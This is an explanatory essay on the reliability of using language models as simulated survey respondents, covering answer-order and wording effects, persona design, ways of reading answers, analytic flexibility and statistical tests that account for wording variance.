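Some order effects may be less serious than they look. Mazeika and colleagues argued that when GPT-4o answered "A" whether option A was a car or $3,000, the letter was its way of expressing indifference. Let *s* be the share of runs in which a model chooses the car when the car comes first, and *t* the share when the car comes second. The two orders then give

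combined support for the car = (*s* + *t*)/2

order effect = *s* − *t*

A model that always answers "A" has *s* = 1 and *t* = 0, which gives the largest possible order effect but a combined support of 0.5. An indifferent person who tossed a coin each time would have *s* = *t* = 0.5 and the same combined support. On this view, both sets of answers express indifference between the options and differ only in how they express it.

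The argument is plausible for close choices, and a researcher could test it by raising the sum. Few people would be indifferent between an ordinary car and $300,000, so a model that answered "A" both times because it was indifferent should stop doing so. If it still answered "A" both times, the habit would have nothing to do with how it ranks the options.

Indifference is a poorer explanation for what Rupprecht and colleagues found. Many of their scales had a middle option, and the questions normally included a way to decline to answer, so a model had other ways to avoid taking a side. A model that picks "very important" when that option is listed last, and "not important" when that one is, has given opposite answers to the same question. It would be rash to treat their average, which falls in the middle of the scale, as a moderate view.

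Publishing only the combined result for both answer orders also hides whether the public is divided or indifferent, which matters for an AI's values. Suppose a hundred simulated citizens are asked whether an assistant should report its user to the authorities or keep quiet. If fifty firmly favour reporting and fifty firmly favour silence, the combined support for reporting is 0.5 and the order effect is zero. If all hundred are indifferent and always answer "A", whichever option it labels, the combined support is again 0.5, but the order effect is 1. A company has good reason to be cautious when the public is divided, because half will object to whatever it does, whereas an indifferent public would accept either rule.

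### Why a saturated answer can neither pass nor fail

Kang tested whether question-order effects in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, satisfy the QQ equality. This is the regularity that the share of people who give different answers to two questions is the same in either order. Kang gave the model 18 pairs of questions, ten of them from old polls in their original wording, and ran into saturation, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one answer.

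The procedure imitates an interview. The researcher asks the model the first question and records the probability of each of the two answers. The researcher then writes each possible answer into the conversation in turn, as if the model had given it, and asks the second question. Multiplying the probability of each second answer by that of the first answer before it gives the share of each pair of answers, as in the table for Clinton and Gore. Kang repeated everything with the questions in reverse order, and for 13 of the question pairs also swapped the A and B labels on the options.

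Kang called a pair saturated if the model gave one answer a probability above 99% at more than half of the points measured. When the model answered directly, 17 of the 18 pairs were saturated. For eight pairs, the model could also answer as a survey respondent in the year of the original poll, and seven of those were saturated when it did.

Formally, the model satisfied the QQ equality on five of the 18 pairs and violated it on 13. But these verdicts reveal very little, because of how a model turns preferences into probabilities. With two options, the probability of "yes" is

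*P*(yes) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*d*))

where *d* is the difference between the scores that the model gives to "yes" and "no". Suppose that a change of wording always lowers *d* by 2. If *d* starts at 7, the probability of "yes" falls from 99.9% to 99.3%, and the model appears not to have reacted. If *d* starts at 1, the probability falls from 73% to 27%, and the model appears to have changed its mind. The wording had the same effect on the scores both times.

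A saturated model can therefore pass the neutral half of the test simply because its answers have no room to move visibly. It fails the other half for the same reason, since its answers don't visibly shift with wordings that sway people. When a change does push it past the tipping point, nearly the whole distribution flips at once, which looks like a huge wording effect. In one of Kang's pairs, from a 1979 survey, the difference that should be zero under the equality was −0.01 with direct questions and −1.00, the largest failure possible, with the survey-respondent instruction.

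The passes could be just as misleading. On another pair, when one question came first, the model answered yes to both 39% of the time and no to both 61% of the time. When the other came first, it answered no to both every time. Changing the order therefore shifted the share of yes answers by 39 points, but the equality still held exactly because the share of differing answers was zero in both orders. By contrast, in the human data on Clinton and Gore, about 22% of people gave different answers about the two men.

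Swapping the labels A and B reversed the verdict on four of the 13 pairs. On one pair, the difference was −0.56 with one labelling and +0.92 with the other, and their average, +0.18, is far from both. A researcher who had used only one labelling would have seen no sign of a problem, because the basic technical checks all passed. The model kept to the permitted answers, and the probabilities matched the answers it wrote in the samples that Kang checked.

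Kang limits the result to this one small model and this way of reading its answers. Saturation might also matter less in a full simulated sample, because real people each give one answer too, and the spread in a poll comes from differences between them. If a thousand simulated respondents were each certain but disagreed with one another, a new wording could flip some of them and move the total gradually, much as it does with the public. Kang used a single generic respondent, so the pilot can't show whether varied personas would do this.

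In *AI as Respondent*, Peng, Aassve and Cavalli (2026) built personas from the profiles of real respondents in China and the United States, and had five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, rate descriptions of families. The variance of the models' ratings ranged from 1.1 to 2.1, compared with 2.4 to 2.6 for people. So varied personas produced disagreement, but less than among real people.

### Predicting experiments on real people

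The strongest evidence for simulation comes from a *Nature* study by Ashokkumar, Hewitt, Ghezae and Willer (2026). They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. In each experiment, different groups read different texts. The researchers had GPT-4 answer as people from a representative sample would after reading each text, then used the differences between the simulated groups to predict how much each text had changed the real answers.

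GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. The correlation remained high for experiments that nobody had published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended, so the model can't simply have remembered the results. Open models also did well. These results are much better than one would expect from the studies of typos and reversed options, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

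However, GPT-4 predicted effects around twice the size of the real ones, as Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology points out in a commentary on the study. Correlation doesn't measure this exaggeration, and would be a perfect 1 even if every prediction were exactly double the real effect. The exaggeration hardly matters for choosing the more persuasive of two messages. But suppose that 55% of the public supports a principle and a new phrase would really lower this by 4 points. A simulation that predicts a drop of 8 points would wrongly show the principle losing its majority. Researchers could correct for a consistent exaggeration by halving every prediction, but an average of twice the real size doesn't guarantee that each effect is doubled.

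The study covers changes in content as well as wording, and the headline correlation doesn't separate them. Bickley describes the treatments as messages and interventions. A message usually contains facts or reasons, and a model trained on a great deal of argument can guess which reasons people will find convincing. "Forbid" and "not allow" contain no reasons, so to predict Rugg's gap, a model has to predict how people react to a different verb when the policy stays the same. GPT-4 might be good at this as well, but its success with persuasive messages can't establish that. Someone would have to calculate the correlation for only the experiments in which nothing but the wording changed.

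Such experiments also provide little evidence about whether simulated respondents hold still when people do. Researchers pay for a national experiment because they expect a treatment to have an effect, and few would spend the money to learn whether "24 hours" gets the same answer as "a day". Some of the treatments presumably had no effect, and predicting large effects for those would have lowered the correlation. This is somewhat reassuring, but simulated respondents that hold still when a message fails to persuade people could still change their answers because of a typo.

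Other studies also find that models predict the direction of effects well but the details poorly. In a second collection of 15 very large experiments covering 606 effects, Ashokkumar and colleagues found lower correlations, though they were comparable to those for experts' pooled forecasts. The models Peng and colleagues tested got the direction and ranking of the human effects broadly right. Like people, they gave higher ratings to families with better communication, more respect in the community and higher incomes. But they overvalued harmony and respect, and they missed the differences between men's and women's answers.

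*The AI interviewer* summarises a study by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 repeated 154 psychology experiments. It reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, which are effects whose size depends on something else, such as who is answering. The finding that "the freedom" sways Germans but not Icelanders is an interaction, as is the effect of any phrase that appeals to one party and puts off the other. If these figures carried over to wording effects, a simulation would often predict correctly that a phrase raises support overall, but would be wrong about half the time on whether it does so more in one group than another. A constitution that requires agreement across opposing groups, like the one Huang and colleagues compiled, depends on these group differences.

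Training might help simulated respondents react to wording as people do. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on data from past experiments to make them better at simulating the results. A model trained on survey researchers' eighty years of split-ballot experiments might learn which phrases change people's answers. It would also need examples in which the wording changed and people's answers didn't, or it could learn that every change has an effect.

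### Old questions and new ones

None of the studies above put the classic split-ballot questions to a leading model of late 2026, although Rugg's question seems an obvious test. Kang's study came closest, using ten old question pairs, but it tested a small model. GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 and Qwen3-4B are all far weaker than the best current models, so their failures are weak evidence about what a current model would do.

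But a strong model has very probably read about the classic questions, since textbooks and papers have discussed Rugg's result for decades. If it answered with 75% and 54%, it might be reproducing the published figures without being able to predict how people would react to the same pair of verbs in a question about AI. Kang tried to detect this kind of memory by replacing the names in three of the old question pairs. The model's sensitivity to question order changed substantially on one of them, but three pairs are too few to conclude much either way.

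Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, give stronger evidence that familiar material makes a model seem more like people than it is. They slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research, and the models' ratings became significantly less similar to people's, by an amount that varied from model to model. They argue that models are likely to differ from people on new material in general, and advise researchers to check how closely models match people in each new experiment.

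This result doesn't necessarily contradict GPT-4's success on unpublished experiments, because the two studies measured different things. Schröder and colleagues compared people's ratings of particular scenarios with models' ratings, while Ashokkumar and colleagues compared the differences between groups who had read different texts. An error that is the same in both groups counts against a simulation in the first comparison but cancels out in the second, when one group's result is subtracted from the other's.

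A model is unlikely to have read how the public reacts to "overrule him" in the invented question about holding an elderly man's payment, so it would have to work out the effect instead of recalling it. GPT-4's record with new experiments suggests that a model could get the direction right. But it might also change its answers when "a day" becomes "24 hours", and the studies of typos and paraphrases are a good reason to test for that before trusting its result for "overrule him".

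## Which choices besides the question's wording change a simulated result?

A question makes up only a small part of what a simulated respondent reads. When Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCBO*, estimated the cost of simulating answers to the World Values Survey, the average question was 71 tokens long, while the instructions and information about the respondent took up 491. A researcher also has to write that text, decide how many questions to put in one conversation, and choose how to turn the model's output into an answer. Even if the company settled every word of its question about the elderly man's payment, the resulting percentage could still depend on these other choices.

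### The order of the traits

Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, tested whether the order in which a persona prompt lists a person's traits affects the model's answers. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer 30 policy questions as 200 respondents to a 2021 American survey, and repeated this 100 times, shuffling the demographic and ideological details but keeping their content and wording the same. Between the lowest and highest runs, support differed by 5.9 points on strengthening the border patrol and by 19.9 points on abortion in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life. The majority changed sides on two questions, with support ranging from 36.2% to 52.3% for cutting police spending and from 44.4% to 58.4% for joining the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement.

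These are the extremes of 100 runs. The standard deviation between runs was 1.3 to 4.0 points, so two orders picked at random would typically differ by about 1.5 to 4.5 points. Some of that is chance, because a model can answer differently when nothing in the prompt has changed. But on the abortion question, where average support was 30.6%, chance alone would give a standard deviation of at most

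√(0.306 × 0.694 / 200) = 0.033

or 3.3 points, and the observed figure was 4.0. The paper is an unfinished draft and the model is an old one, so these numbers may not carry over to current models. Even so, few researchers would think to test whether "Republican" should come before or after "aged 43".

### Who wrote the description

Census tables don't record what people believe or do for fun, so researchers often have a language model add the missing details. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested how this affects the results. Their simplest personas were real combinations of age, sex, race and state from the US Census Bureau. In a second version, a model added objective details such as income and occupation. In a third, it also added subjective details such as political affiliation and hobbies, and in a fourth, it wrote a free description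 of the person. They generated about a million personas with six open models.

Results moved further to the left as models wrote more of the persona. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and simulated their votes in the 2024 presidential election, the bare census profiles came closest to the real result, while the free-form descriptions gave every state to the Democrats. The same shift appeared for 2016 and 2020, although the models had presumably read about those elections, and it persisted when one model wrote the personas and another cast the votes. It also appeared on questions with no obvious party line. Personas with more model-written detail were more likely to prefer *La La Land* to *Transformers*, but there were no human answers to show which preference was closer to the public's.

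Argyle and colleagues, who introduced silicon sampling, took their mix of backstories from a survey because a model's own mix is skewed. When a model generates people's politics and pastimes instead, that skew returns, which helps explain the drift. The model-written descriptions also became more positive as they grew longer, so a vivid biography may seem more lifelike but represent the public less well.

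Real details about the respondents are more useful. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models answer 68 questions about work as 100 Lithuanian employees, and scored each model from 0 to 1 on how well it reproduced the patterns in the real answers. Giving the models the employees' full profiles raised the score by an average of 0.18 over giving them no profile. But adding details didn't always help. The average score was 0.67 with only gender and age, fell to 0.61 when the researchers added job role and education, and reached 0.70 with the full profile. When they wrote the profile as a paragraph instead of a list, the typical model's score changed by 0.05 and the ranking of the models changed considerably, but the paragraph also left out two of the details.

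### Traits that count for too much

Accurate details can still have too much influence on the answers. For *Answering the persona, not the person*, the researchers built 14,000 personas from real respondents in 28 European countries. Each had 31 traits, including 21 personal values, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered 15 attitude questions for each one. The researchers then calculated how much variation in the answers the traits could predict, as a share of the variation in people's real answers:

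explained variance = *R*² × Var(simulated answers) / Var(real answers)

where *R*² is the share of the simulated variation that the traits predict. The result was 0.62 for Gemini and 0.47 for GPT-5-mini. The same traits explained only 0.19 of the variation among the people themselves, whose answers depended mostly on things that weren't in the description.

Persona traits that resemble the question tended to have the most influence on the simulated answer. When GPT-5-mini answered whether the government should reduce income differences, the value the persona placed on equal treatment accounted for 67% of the predictable variation. Among real people, it accounted for 14%, and country of residence was the best predictor. When the researchers withheld the three most influential traits for each question, the predictable variation fell by about half.

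Choosing which traits to list therefore comes close to choosing the answer. If the company's description of Denise mentions that she guards her privacy, the simulated Denise will probably want the assistant to keep its user's confidence. If it mentions that she respects the law, she may want the assistant to report. A real bus driver could have both traits. However, the European study may overstate the influence of values, because every prompt listed them last, directly before the question.

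Models sometimes reproduce differences between groups without exaggerating them. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed one detail of a profile at a time and found that switching between manager and non-manager moved the answers by an average of 0.49 standard deviations, close to the gap of 0.46 between real managers and other employees. Changing gender moved the answers by only 0.06, and real men and women didn't differ detectably either.

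### One conversation or many

Li, Wang and colleagues estimate that simulating the whole World Values Survey with a fresh conversation for every question would take 25 million prompts and cost at least $11,017 with Gemini 3.8 Flash or $58,552 with Claude Fable 5. Putting several questions in one prompt is cheaper, but each answer then becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next. If the simulated Denise happens to choose "confidential" on the first question, her later answers will tend to suit a person who chose confidentiality. In separate conversations, she could favour privacy in one and reporting in the next.

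Linking a model's answers to related questions can help, because people's answers to those questions are also connected. In *SCBO*, Li and colleagues grouped related questions and put the easier ones first. Across four surveys and four models, this used less than half the tokens of asking one question at a time and generally predicted answers more accurately. Linking may not explain all of the gain in accuracy, since the prompts also included some of each respondent's real answers, which grouped questions could share.

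Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested five models with 30 respondents, putting all 68 questions in one prompt or splitting them across three or 12 prompts. They divided the average change in a score by the spread of the individual changes. Compared with one prompt, three prompts produced changes of 0.24 to 0.35, depending on the model, and with 12 prompts the change reached 1.26 for Llama 4 Maverick. Repeating an identical run with 100 respondents gives about 0.09, and with 30 it would give somewhat more. They prefer the single prompt because it keeps the persona consistent, but measuring how far the other layouts depart from it doesn't show which layout is closest to the employees' own answers.

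Simulated answers can also be too consistent. In the single prompt, the models failed a standard test for keeping related attitudes distinct on 67% of the pairs tested, compared with 33% for people. This could matter for a constitution like the one Huang and colleagues compiled, because their software sorted participants into opinion groups by their votes. Simulated voters with unnaturally consistent opinions might form groups that don't exist in the public.

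Earlier questions also affect comparisons between groups. In an American survey experiment, people supported affordable housing less when it would be an eighth of a mile from their home than when it would be two miles away. On a four-point scale, the drop was 0.285 points larger for homeowners than for renters. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with eight open models and compared their answers with those of 843 of the real respondents. Qwen 2.5 14B came closest, with a drop 0.242 points larger for homeowners than for renters.

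That figure averages two very different results. Half of the simulated respondents considered the nearby project first, and half considered the distant one first. The gap between owners and renters differed by 0.367 between the two halves, which implies a gap of about 0.06 with the nearby project first and 0.43 with the distant one first. A researcher using only one order would have found either almost no gap or one much larger than the real respondents' gap. Among the real respondents, the order had no detectable effect on the gap.

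Cai and colleagues also changed the task they gave Qwen while keeping the person and the questions the same. Compared with simple role play, asking Qwen to predict the person's answer shifted the effect of distance by 0.245 points in favour of the nearby project. Asking it to complete a survey record shifted the effect by 0.611 points, nearly as much as the effect itself in Qwen's main run (0.644).

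Some sessions don't produce usable answers. Mistral 7B completed every session in the main experiment, but only 171 of 720 in an experiment that varied what came before the housing questions. Of the 180 matched sets of sessions planned for that experiment, only 29 were complete, all of them for Democrats. Dropping incomplete cases, as researchers often do, would have left a simulated public with no Republicans or independents. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė instead sent invalid answers back to the model with a stricter reminder. This fills the gaps, but the respondents who needed the reminder answered a different prompt from everyone else.

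### From text to answer

The model's output still has to become a vote for one of the options. Ahnert and colleagues compared eight ways of doing this with ten open models on questions from American and German surveys. The table gives their results for votes in the 2017 German election, and a last column that covers all four surveys. The second column shows how much better each method matched individual voters than first-token probabilities did, on a scale from 0 to 1 that counts every party equally. The third shows the change in the distance between simulated and real results for groups such as women or people in their thirties, where a negative figure is an improvement. This distance is

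½ Σ |*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*|

where *pᵢ* and *qᵢ* are the simulated and real shares for option *i*. The last column shows how well the largest models agreed with themselves when the researchers reversed the options or added letters to them, with 1 for perfect agreement.

| Method | Match with individuals | Distance for groups | Agreement across option formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | baseline | baseline | 0.27 |
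| First token, valid options only | +0.051 | *+0.044* | 0.53 |
| First token after "My answer is" | +0.069 | −0.120 | 0.32 |
| Forced label | +0.242 | −0.165 | 0.74 |
| Reasons, then forced label | +0.219 | −0.197 | 0.69 |
| Written percentages | +0.233 | −0.219 | 0.60 |
| Free text, classified into an option | +0.215 | −0.174 | 0.76 |
| Free text, converted to percentages | +0.212 | −0.216 | 0.69 |

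The figure in italics could be due to chance. On these questions, a forced label is the best way to guess an individual's vote, and having the model write percentages is the best way to estimate a group's votes. First-token probabilities, a popular method that Argyle and colleagues used, do badly at both tasks.

But the ranking changes with the survey. On votes in the 2016 American election, six of the other seven methods matched individuals significantly better than first-token probabilities, but none estimated groups significantly better, and three did significantly worse. So a researcher who wanted group results and tested only on that election would have had little reason to reject first-token probabilities, even though they perform so poorly on German votes.

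Asking a model for reasons can also change its answer. Cai and colleagues had three models answer the housing questions directly, and then again with a short explanation either before or after the choice. When the explanation came first, the choice differed from the direct answer in 21% of cases for Qwen, 30% for Phi-4 and 35% for Gemma 3. When it came afterwards, the figures were 4%, 21% and 1%. An explanation written after the choice can't influence it, so the differences in that case come from chance and the altered instructions. Reasoning first therefore probably caused most of the change in Gemma 3's answers, but less than half of the change in Phi-4's. Gemma 3's answers also became less supportive of the housing, by 0.36 points on average.

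### Asking the model to be sincere

Models often give more socially acceptable answers than the public does on subjects such as race or refugees. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, tested four remedies on ten questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies, using three models and 5,441 simulated respondents. The first was a paragraph like those that introduce sensitive questions in surveys of people, with a request for sincerity and a promise that nobody would judge the answers. The others were an instruction to value logic and evidence, a reversed version of the question, and a version in neutral language that asked what "this respondent" would think.

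The request for sincerity and the appeal to logic both made the answers more uniform, and neither brought them systematically closer to the public's. Chapala and colleagues had suspected that the promise might backfire, because a model may treat talk of judgment as a sign that it is being evaluated. Reversing the question had mixed results.

The neutral version helped the most, but this result is hard to interpret because some of the reworded questions asked about a policy where the original had asked about a group or a social trend. The real respondents answered only the original questions, and the new wording might have changed their answers too. If so, the simulated answers to the new questions would match the human answers to the original ones partly by luck.

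Other researchers got different results with such instructions. Li, Chen and colleagues tried several prompts that encouraged neutrality and saw no substantial difference. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė kept an instruction against socially desirable answers because several models kept choosing the middle of the scale in pilot runs without it. An instruction that works on one model may have no effect on another, or may change the other model's answers without making them more accurate.

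### 252 defensible set-ups

Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured the combined effect of such choices. The study varied the model (nine of them), its temperature or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic information it was given (none, age and gender, or a full profile), and whether it received the questions all at once, one questionnaire at a time or one by one. This gave 252 set-ups, and Cummins considers most or all of the choices defensible. Each set-up simulated the same 85 people filling in two questionnaires, one measuring the belief that people get what they deserve and the other comparing gut feelings towards African-Americans and European-Americans.

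Among the real people, scores on the two questionnaires had a correlation of 0.26. Among the simulated people, the correlation ranged from −0.26 to 0.71, so depending on the set-up, a researcher could report that the two attitudes are strongly related, unrelated or opposed. The most accurate set-up, which used GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1 with full profiles and one question at a time, gave 0.24. Changing only the temperature to 0, 0.5 or 1.5 gave 0.17, 0.00 and −0.18 respectively, an irregular pattern that would be hard to predict from what temperature does.

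Part of this spread is chance, because there were only 85 respondents. Even if every set-up had the same underlying correlation, the average of 0.21, sampling error would scatter more than 200 results between roughly −0.1 and 0.5. The actual range is wider, so the choices also matter. An analyst who runs a single set-up can't tell how much of the result comes from chance and how much from the choices.

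No set-up was best on every measure. Cummins also checked how well each one ranked the 85 people and how closely it reproduced the spread of their answers. Set-ups that ranked people relatively well on one questionnaire tended to do so on the other (a correlation of 0.40), though even the best rankings were poor. But how well a set-up reproduced the spread on one questionnaire barely predicted how well it did so on the other (a correlation of 0.12, which could be chance). Two questionnaires are too few to generalise from, but the result is a reason to doubt that settings tuned on an old question with known answers will work for a new question about AI.

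The 252 set-ups also leave out most of the choices described above. Combining them with the eight ways of reading an answer would give 2,016 set-ups, and changing the order of the traits or adding a request for sincerity would give still more.

With so many options, an analyst can arrive at a preferred result without intending to cheat. Suppose someone at the company expects the public to want the assistant to hold the elderly man's payment. The first simulation shows 44% support. This looks wrong, so the analyst checks the set-up, notices that the personas have no occupations and adds them. The next run shows 47%. The analyst then reads that first-token probabilities are unreliable, switches to forced labels and gets 56%. This looks right, so the analyst stops checking. Both changes were reasonable, and the analyst might have made them anyway, but nobody would have looked for a problem if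 the first run had shown 56%.

The odds favour this kind of search. If one defensible set-up in three shows a majority, an analyst who stops at the first majority will find one within *k* attempts with probability

1 − (2/3)^*k*

which is 70% for three attempts and 87% for five. Real set-ups share models and personas, so their results are less independent than this assumes and the true odds are probably lower.

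Cummins compares the problem to one that psychologists have known about for years, in which researchers' undisclosed choices about collecting and analysing data produce false findings. Simulation makes the problem worse in one respect, because an analyst can rerun a small simulation quickly and for little money, and may never report the earlier results. A company that dislikes the result of a real survey has to pay for another one and wait for the answers, and its staff will probably notice.

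## Why do more simulated respondents not cancel a wording effect?

A bigger sample of simulated respondents reduces random error but doesn't cancel a wording effect, because every respondent reads the same sentence. Simulated respondents cost so little that a company with an unsteady result could put its question about the elderly man's payment to 100,000 of them instead of 1,000. The usual margin of error would fall from about 3 percentage points to 0.3, but that margin covers only chance variation in which respondents the computer drew and how each one answered. If the words "24 hours" make the model less likely to say yes, they will probably have that effect on most of the personas.

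### The three parts of a simulated answer

Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, describe this problem with a statistical model. It works on the log-odds scale, where a probability *p* becomes

logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

so that 50% is 0, 73% is about 1 and 27% is about −1. On this scale, adding a shift can never push a probability below 0% or above 100%. The model for a yes-or-no question is

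logit(*pᵢⱼ*) = logit(*pᵢ*) + *uⱼ* + *εᵢⱼ*

with these symbols:

- *pᵢⱼ* is the probability that persona *i* says yes to wording *j*.
- *pᵢ* is the persona's own leaning, before any effect of wording.
- *uⱼ* is the shift that wording *j* causes in every persona. It averages zero over all wordings and has variance *ρ*/*γ*.
- *εᵢⱼ* is a further shift that wording *j* causes in persona *i* alone. It also averages zero and has variance (1 − *ρ*)/*γ*.
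- *γ* (gamma) measures how steady the model is. The two shifts have a total variance of 1/*γ*, so a higher *γ* means that wording matters less.
- *ρ* (rho) is the part of that variance that all personas share, from 0 (none of it) to 1 (all of it).

Suppose Denise, the invented bus driver, has a leaning of 0.4 (60%). The "24 hours" wording shifts everyone by −0.3, and Denise has a personal shift of +0.1, so she ends at 0.2 (55%). Marcus, the software tester, starts at −0.2 (45%). He gets the same −0.3 and a personal shift of −0.2, so he ends at −0.7 (33%).

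Now let *N* personas each answer *M* wordings, and average the log-odds:

average = (1/*N*) Σ logit(*pᵢ*) + (1/*M*) Σ *uⱼ* + (1/*NM*) Σ *εᵢⱼ*

Averaging independent quantities divides their variance by how many there are. There are *N* × *M* personal shifts but only *M* shared ones, because each wording has a single shared shift however many personas read it. So the variance that wording adds to the average is

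*ρ*/(*γM*) + (1 − *ρ*)/(*γNM*)

More personas shrink the second term toward zero. The first term doesn't contain *N*, so only more wordings can reduce it.

Suppose *ρ* = 0.5, *γ* = 4, and every persona is close to evenly split. With one wording and very many personas, the variance is 0.5/4 = 0.125, so the standard deviation is about 0.35. Near 50%, a small shift in log-odds changes the probability by about a quarter as much, so the typical error is about 9 percentage points. The table shows the errors for other sample sizes, all in percentage points. The second column is the ordinary sampling error when each persona answers once.

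| Personas | Sampling error | Wording error, 1 wording | Wording error, 5 wordings | Wording error, 20 wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 | 9.3 | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 8.9 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 8.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.2 | 8.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

When all simulated respondents are asked the same wording, a thousand of them are about as informative here as 31 independent answers would be if wording had no effect. Adding more respondents could not raise that number above 32.

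The 9-point error depends on the personas being undecided, because the same shift in log-odds hardly moves a probability already close to 0% or 100%. If half the personas were 95% sure of yes and half were 95% sure of no, the shared shift would move the overall yes share by less than 2 points.

Question wording can also shift real people's answers in the same direction, and interviewing more people would not have closed the gap Rugg found between "forbid" and "not allow". But simulated answers make the problem worse because they are so cheap that researchers are encouraged to buy a sample large enough to make the margin of error look negligible.

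### Finding a difference between sneakers and sneakers

Helm and Priebe tested the model on a marketing problem, whether simulated shoppers would rather buy sneakers or boots. They gave ten language models from the Mistral 3 and Qwen 3 families 100 personas, each with an age, gender, occupation, income and marital status. Each persona read a customer's remark, such as "I'd like to buy a pair of sneakers", and said whether it would be interested in the product too. A language model had written 50 versions of the remark about sneakers and 25 about boots. Every persona answered each version 20 times, for a total of 1.5 million answers across the ten models.

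Helm and Priebe tested how often statistical tests find a difference that isn't there by splitting the sneaker remarks into two halves and comparing them as if each half advertised a different product. A sound test with a 5% threshold should report a difference about 5% of the time, but two standard tests did so more than 80% of the time in some settings.

One of these, the sign test, counts how many personas prefer each message. If there were no real difference and the personas were independent, the count would behave like the number of heads in 50 coin tosses, and 33 or more on one side would be significant. But if one half of the remarks happens to contain more phrases that make the model more likely to choose a message, most of the personas will lean that way together. The test treats their answers as 50 independent pieces of evidence, even though their agreement comes largely from the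 same chance difference in phrasing.

Helm and Priebe's equations mistakenly give each wording of one message the same shift as the same-numbered wording of the other. Those shifts would cancel when the test compares the two messages. In the experiment, though, every remark is a different text with its own shift, so the shifts need not cancel, and the false differences are to be expected.

Psychologists have made the same mistake in experiments on people. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) describes a thought experiment that Herbert Clark used in 1973 to explain the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Two experimenters each test people on a few randomly chosen nouns and verbs. One finds a significant difference in favour of nouns and the other finds the reverse, because they tested different words, yet each treats the result as true of all nouns and verbs. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect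 fallacy in task fMRI* makes a similar criticism of brain-scanning experiments. Few researchers would trust a comparison of five highly variable people with five others, but many routinely compare equally small sets of pictures or words.

### A test that counts wordings

Helm and Priebe propose a permutation test, which treats each wording as one piece of evidence instead of each persona. It pairs the wordings of message A with those of message B and works as follows:

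1. For each pair of wordings, subtract the share of yes answers to B from the share of yes answers to A, averaging over all personas and repeats.
2. Average these differences over the pairs. Call the result *T*.
3. Flip the sign of each difference or leave it alone, at random, and average again. Repeat this many times. If the messages don't differ, swapping their labels should make no difference, so these averages show what chance could produce.
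4. The p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as *T*.

Suppose six pairs of wordings give differences of +4, +2, −1, +3, +5 and −2 points. Their average is 1.8 points in favour of A. There are 2⁶ = 64 ways to assign the signs, and 14 of them give an average at least that far from zero, so the p-value is 14/64, or 0.22. The evidence for A is weak, even if each difference comes from a million personas.

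With five pairs, there are 32 ways to assign the signs. Two of them, the original and the one with every sign reversed, match *T* in size, so the p-value can't go below 2/32, or about 0.06, when all 32 are counted. A random selection of them can give a slightly lower p-value. A company that wants to reach the usual 5% threshold needs at least six wordings of each message.

The table shows how often the two tests found a false difference between the halves of the sneaker remarks, with five wordings per half and five repeats. The second column is the typical size of the shared shift, calculated as √(*ρ*/*γ*) from Helm and Priebe's estimates. This size was 0.35 in the illustration above.

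| Model | Shared shift (log-odds) | Sign test, 10 personas | Sign test, 50 personas | Permutation test, 50 personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3B | 0.69 | 18% | 54% | 6% |
| Mistral 8B | 1.13 | 27% | 65% | 2% |
| Mistral 14B | 1.06 | 20% | 59% | 7% |
| Mistral Large | 0.39 | 2% | 44% | 5% |
| Qwen 1.7B | 0.39 | 1% | 59% | 5% |
| Qwen 4B | 0.29 | 0% | 35% | 2% |
| Qwen 8B | 1.40 | 28% | 71% | 3% |
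| Qwen 14B | 1.60 | 32% | 68% | 6% |
| Qwen 32B | 0.80 | 21% | 56% | 4% |

With the sign test, adding personas made the problem worse for all nine models in the table. The tenth model, Qwen 0.6B, never produced a false difference because it answered yes to everything. The shared shift was larger than in the illustration for eight of the nine models, so a typical error of 9 points isn't an extreme assumption for undecided personas.

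More personas also did little to help the permutation test detect the difference between sneakers and boots. With five wordings and five repeats, going from 10 personas to 50 left the detection rate at 16% for Mistral 8B and raised it from 27% to 28% for Qwen 32B. With ten personas and the same total number of answers, Helm and Priebe raised the rate from 18% to 49% for Mistral 8B and from 28% to 73% for Qwen 32B by using 20 wordings and five repeats instead of five wordings and 20 repeats. Some of this gain may come from how coarse the test is with five wordings, but the direction agrees with the variance formula. Their theorem that enough personas will reveal any real difference even with a single wording can't be right, because the test then has only one difference, and flipping its sign doesn't change its size, so the p-value is always 1.

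They advise adding wordings before adding repeats, and in their simulations the best plan used ten times as many wordings as personas. Someone studying public opinion shouldn't copy that ratio, because a few personas can't represent a country. But the company could use more wordings without collecting more answers, by dividing its 1,000 personas at random into 20 groups of 50 and giving each group a different wording. Under the illustrative figures, this would reduce the wording error from about 9 points to 2, and the only extra work would be writing the other 19 versions.

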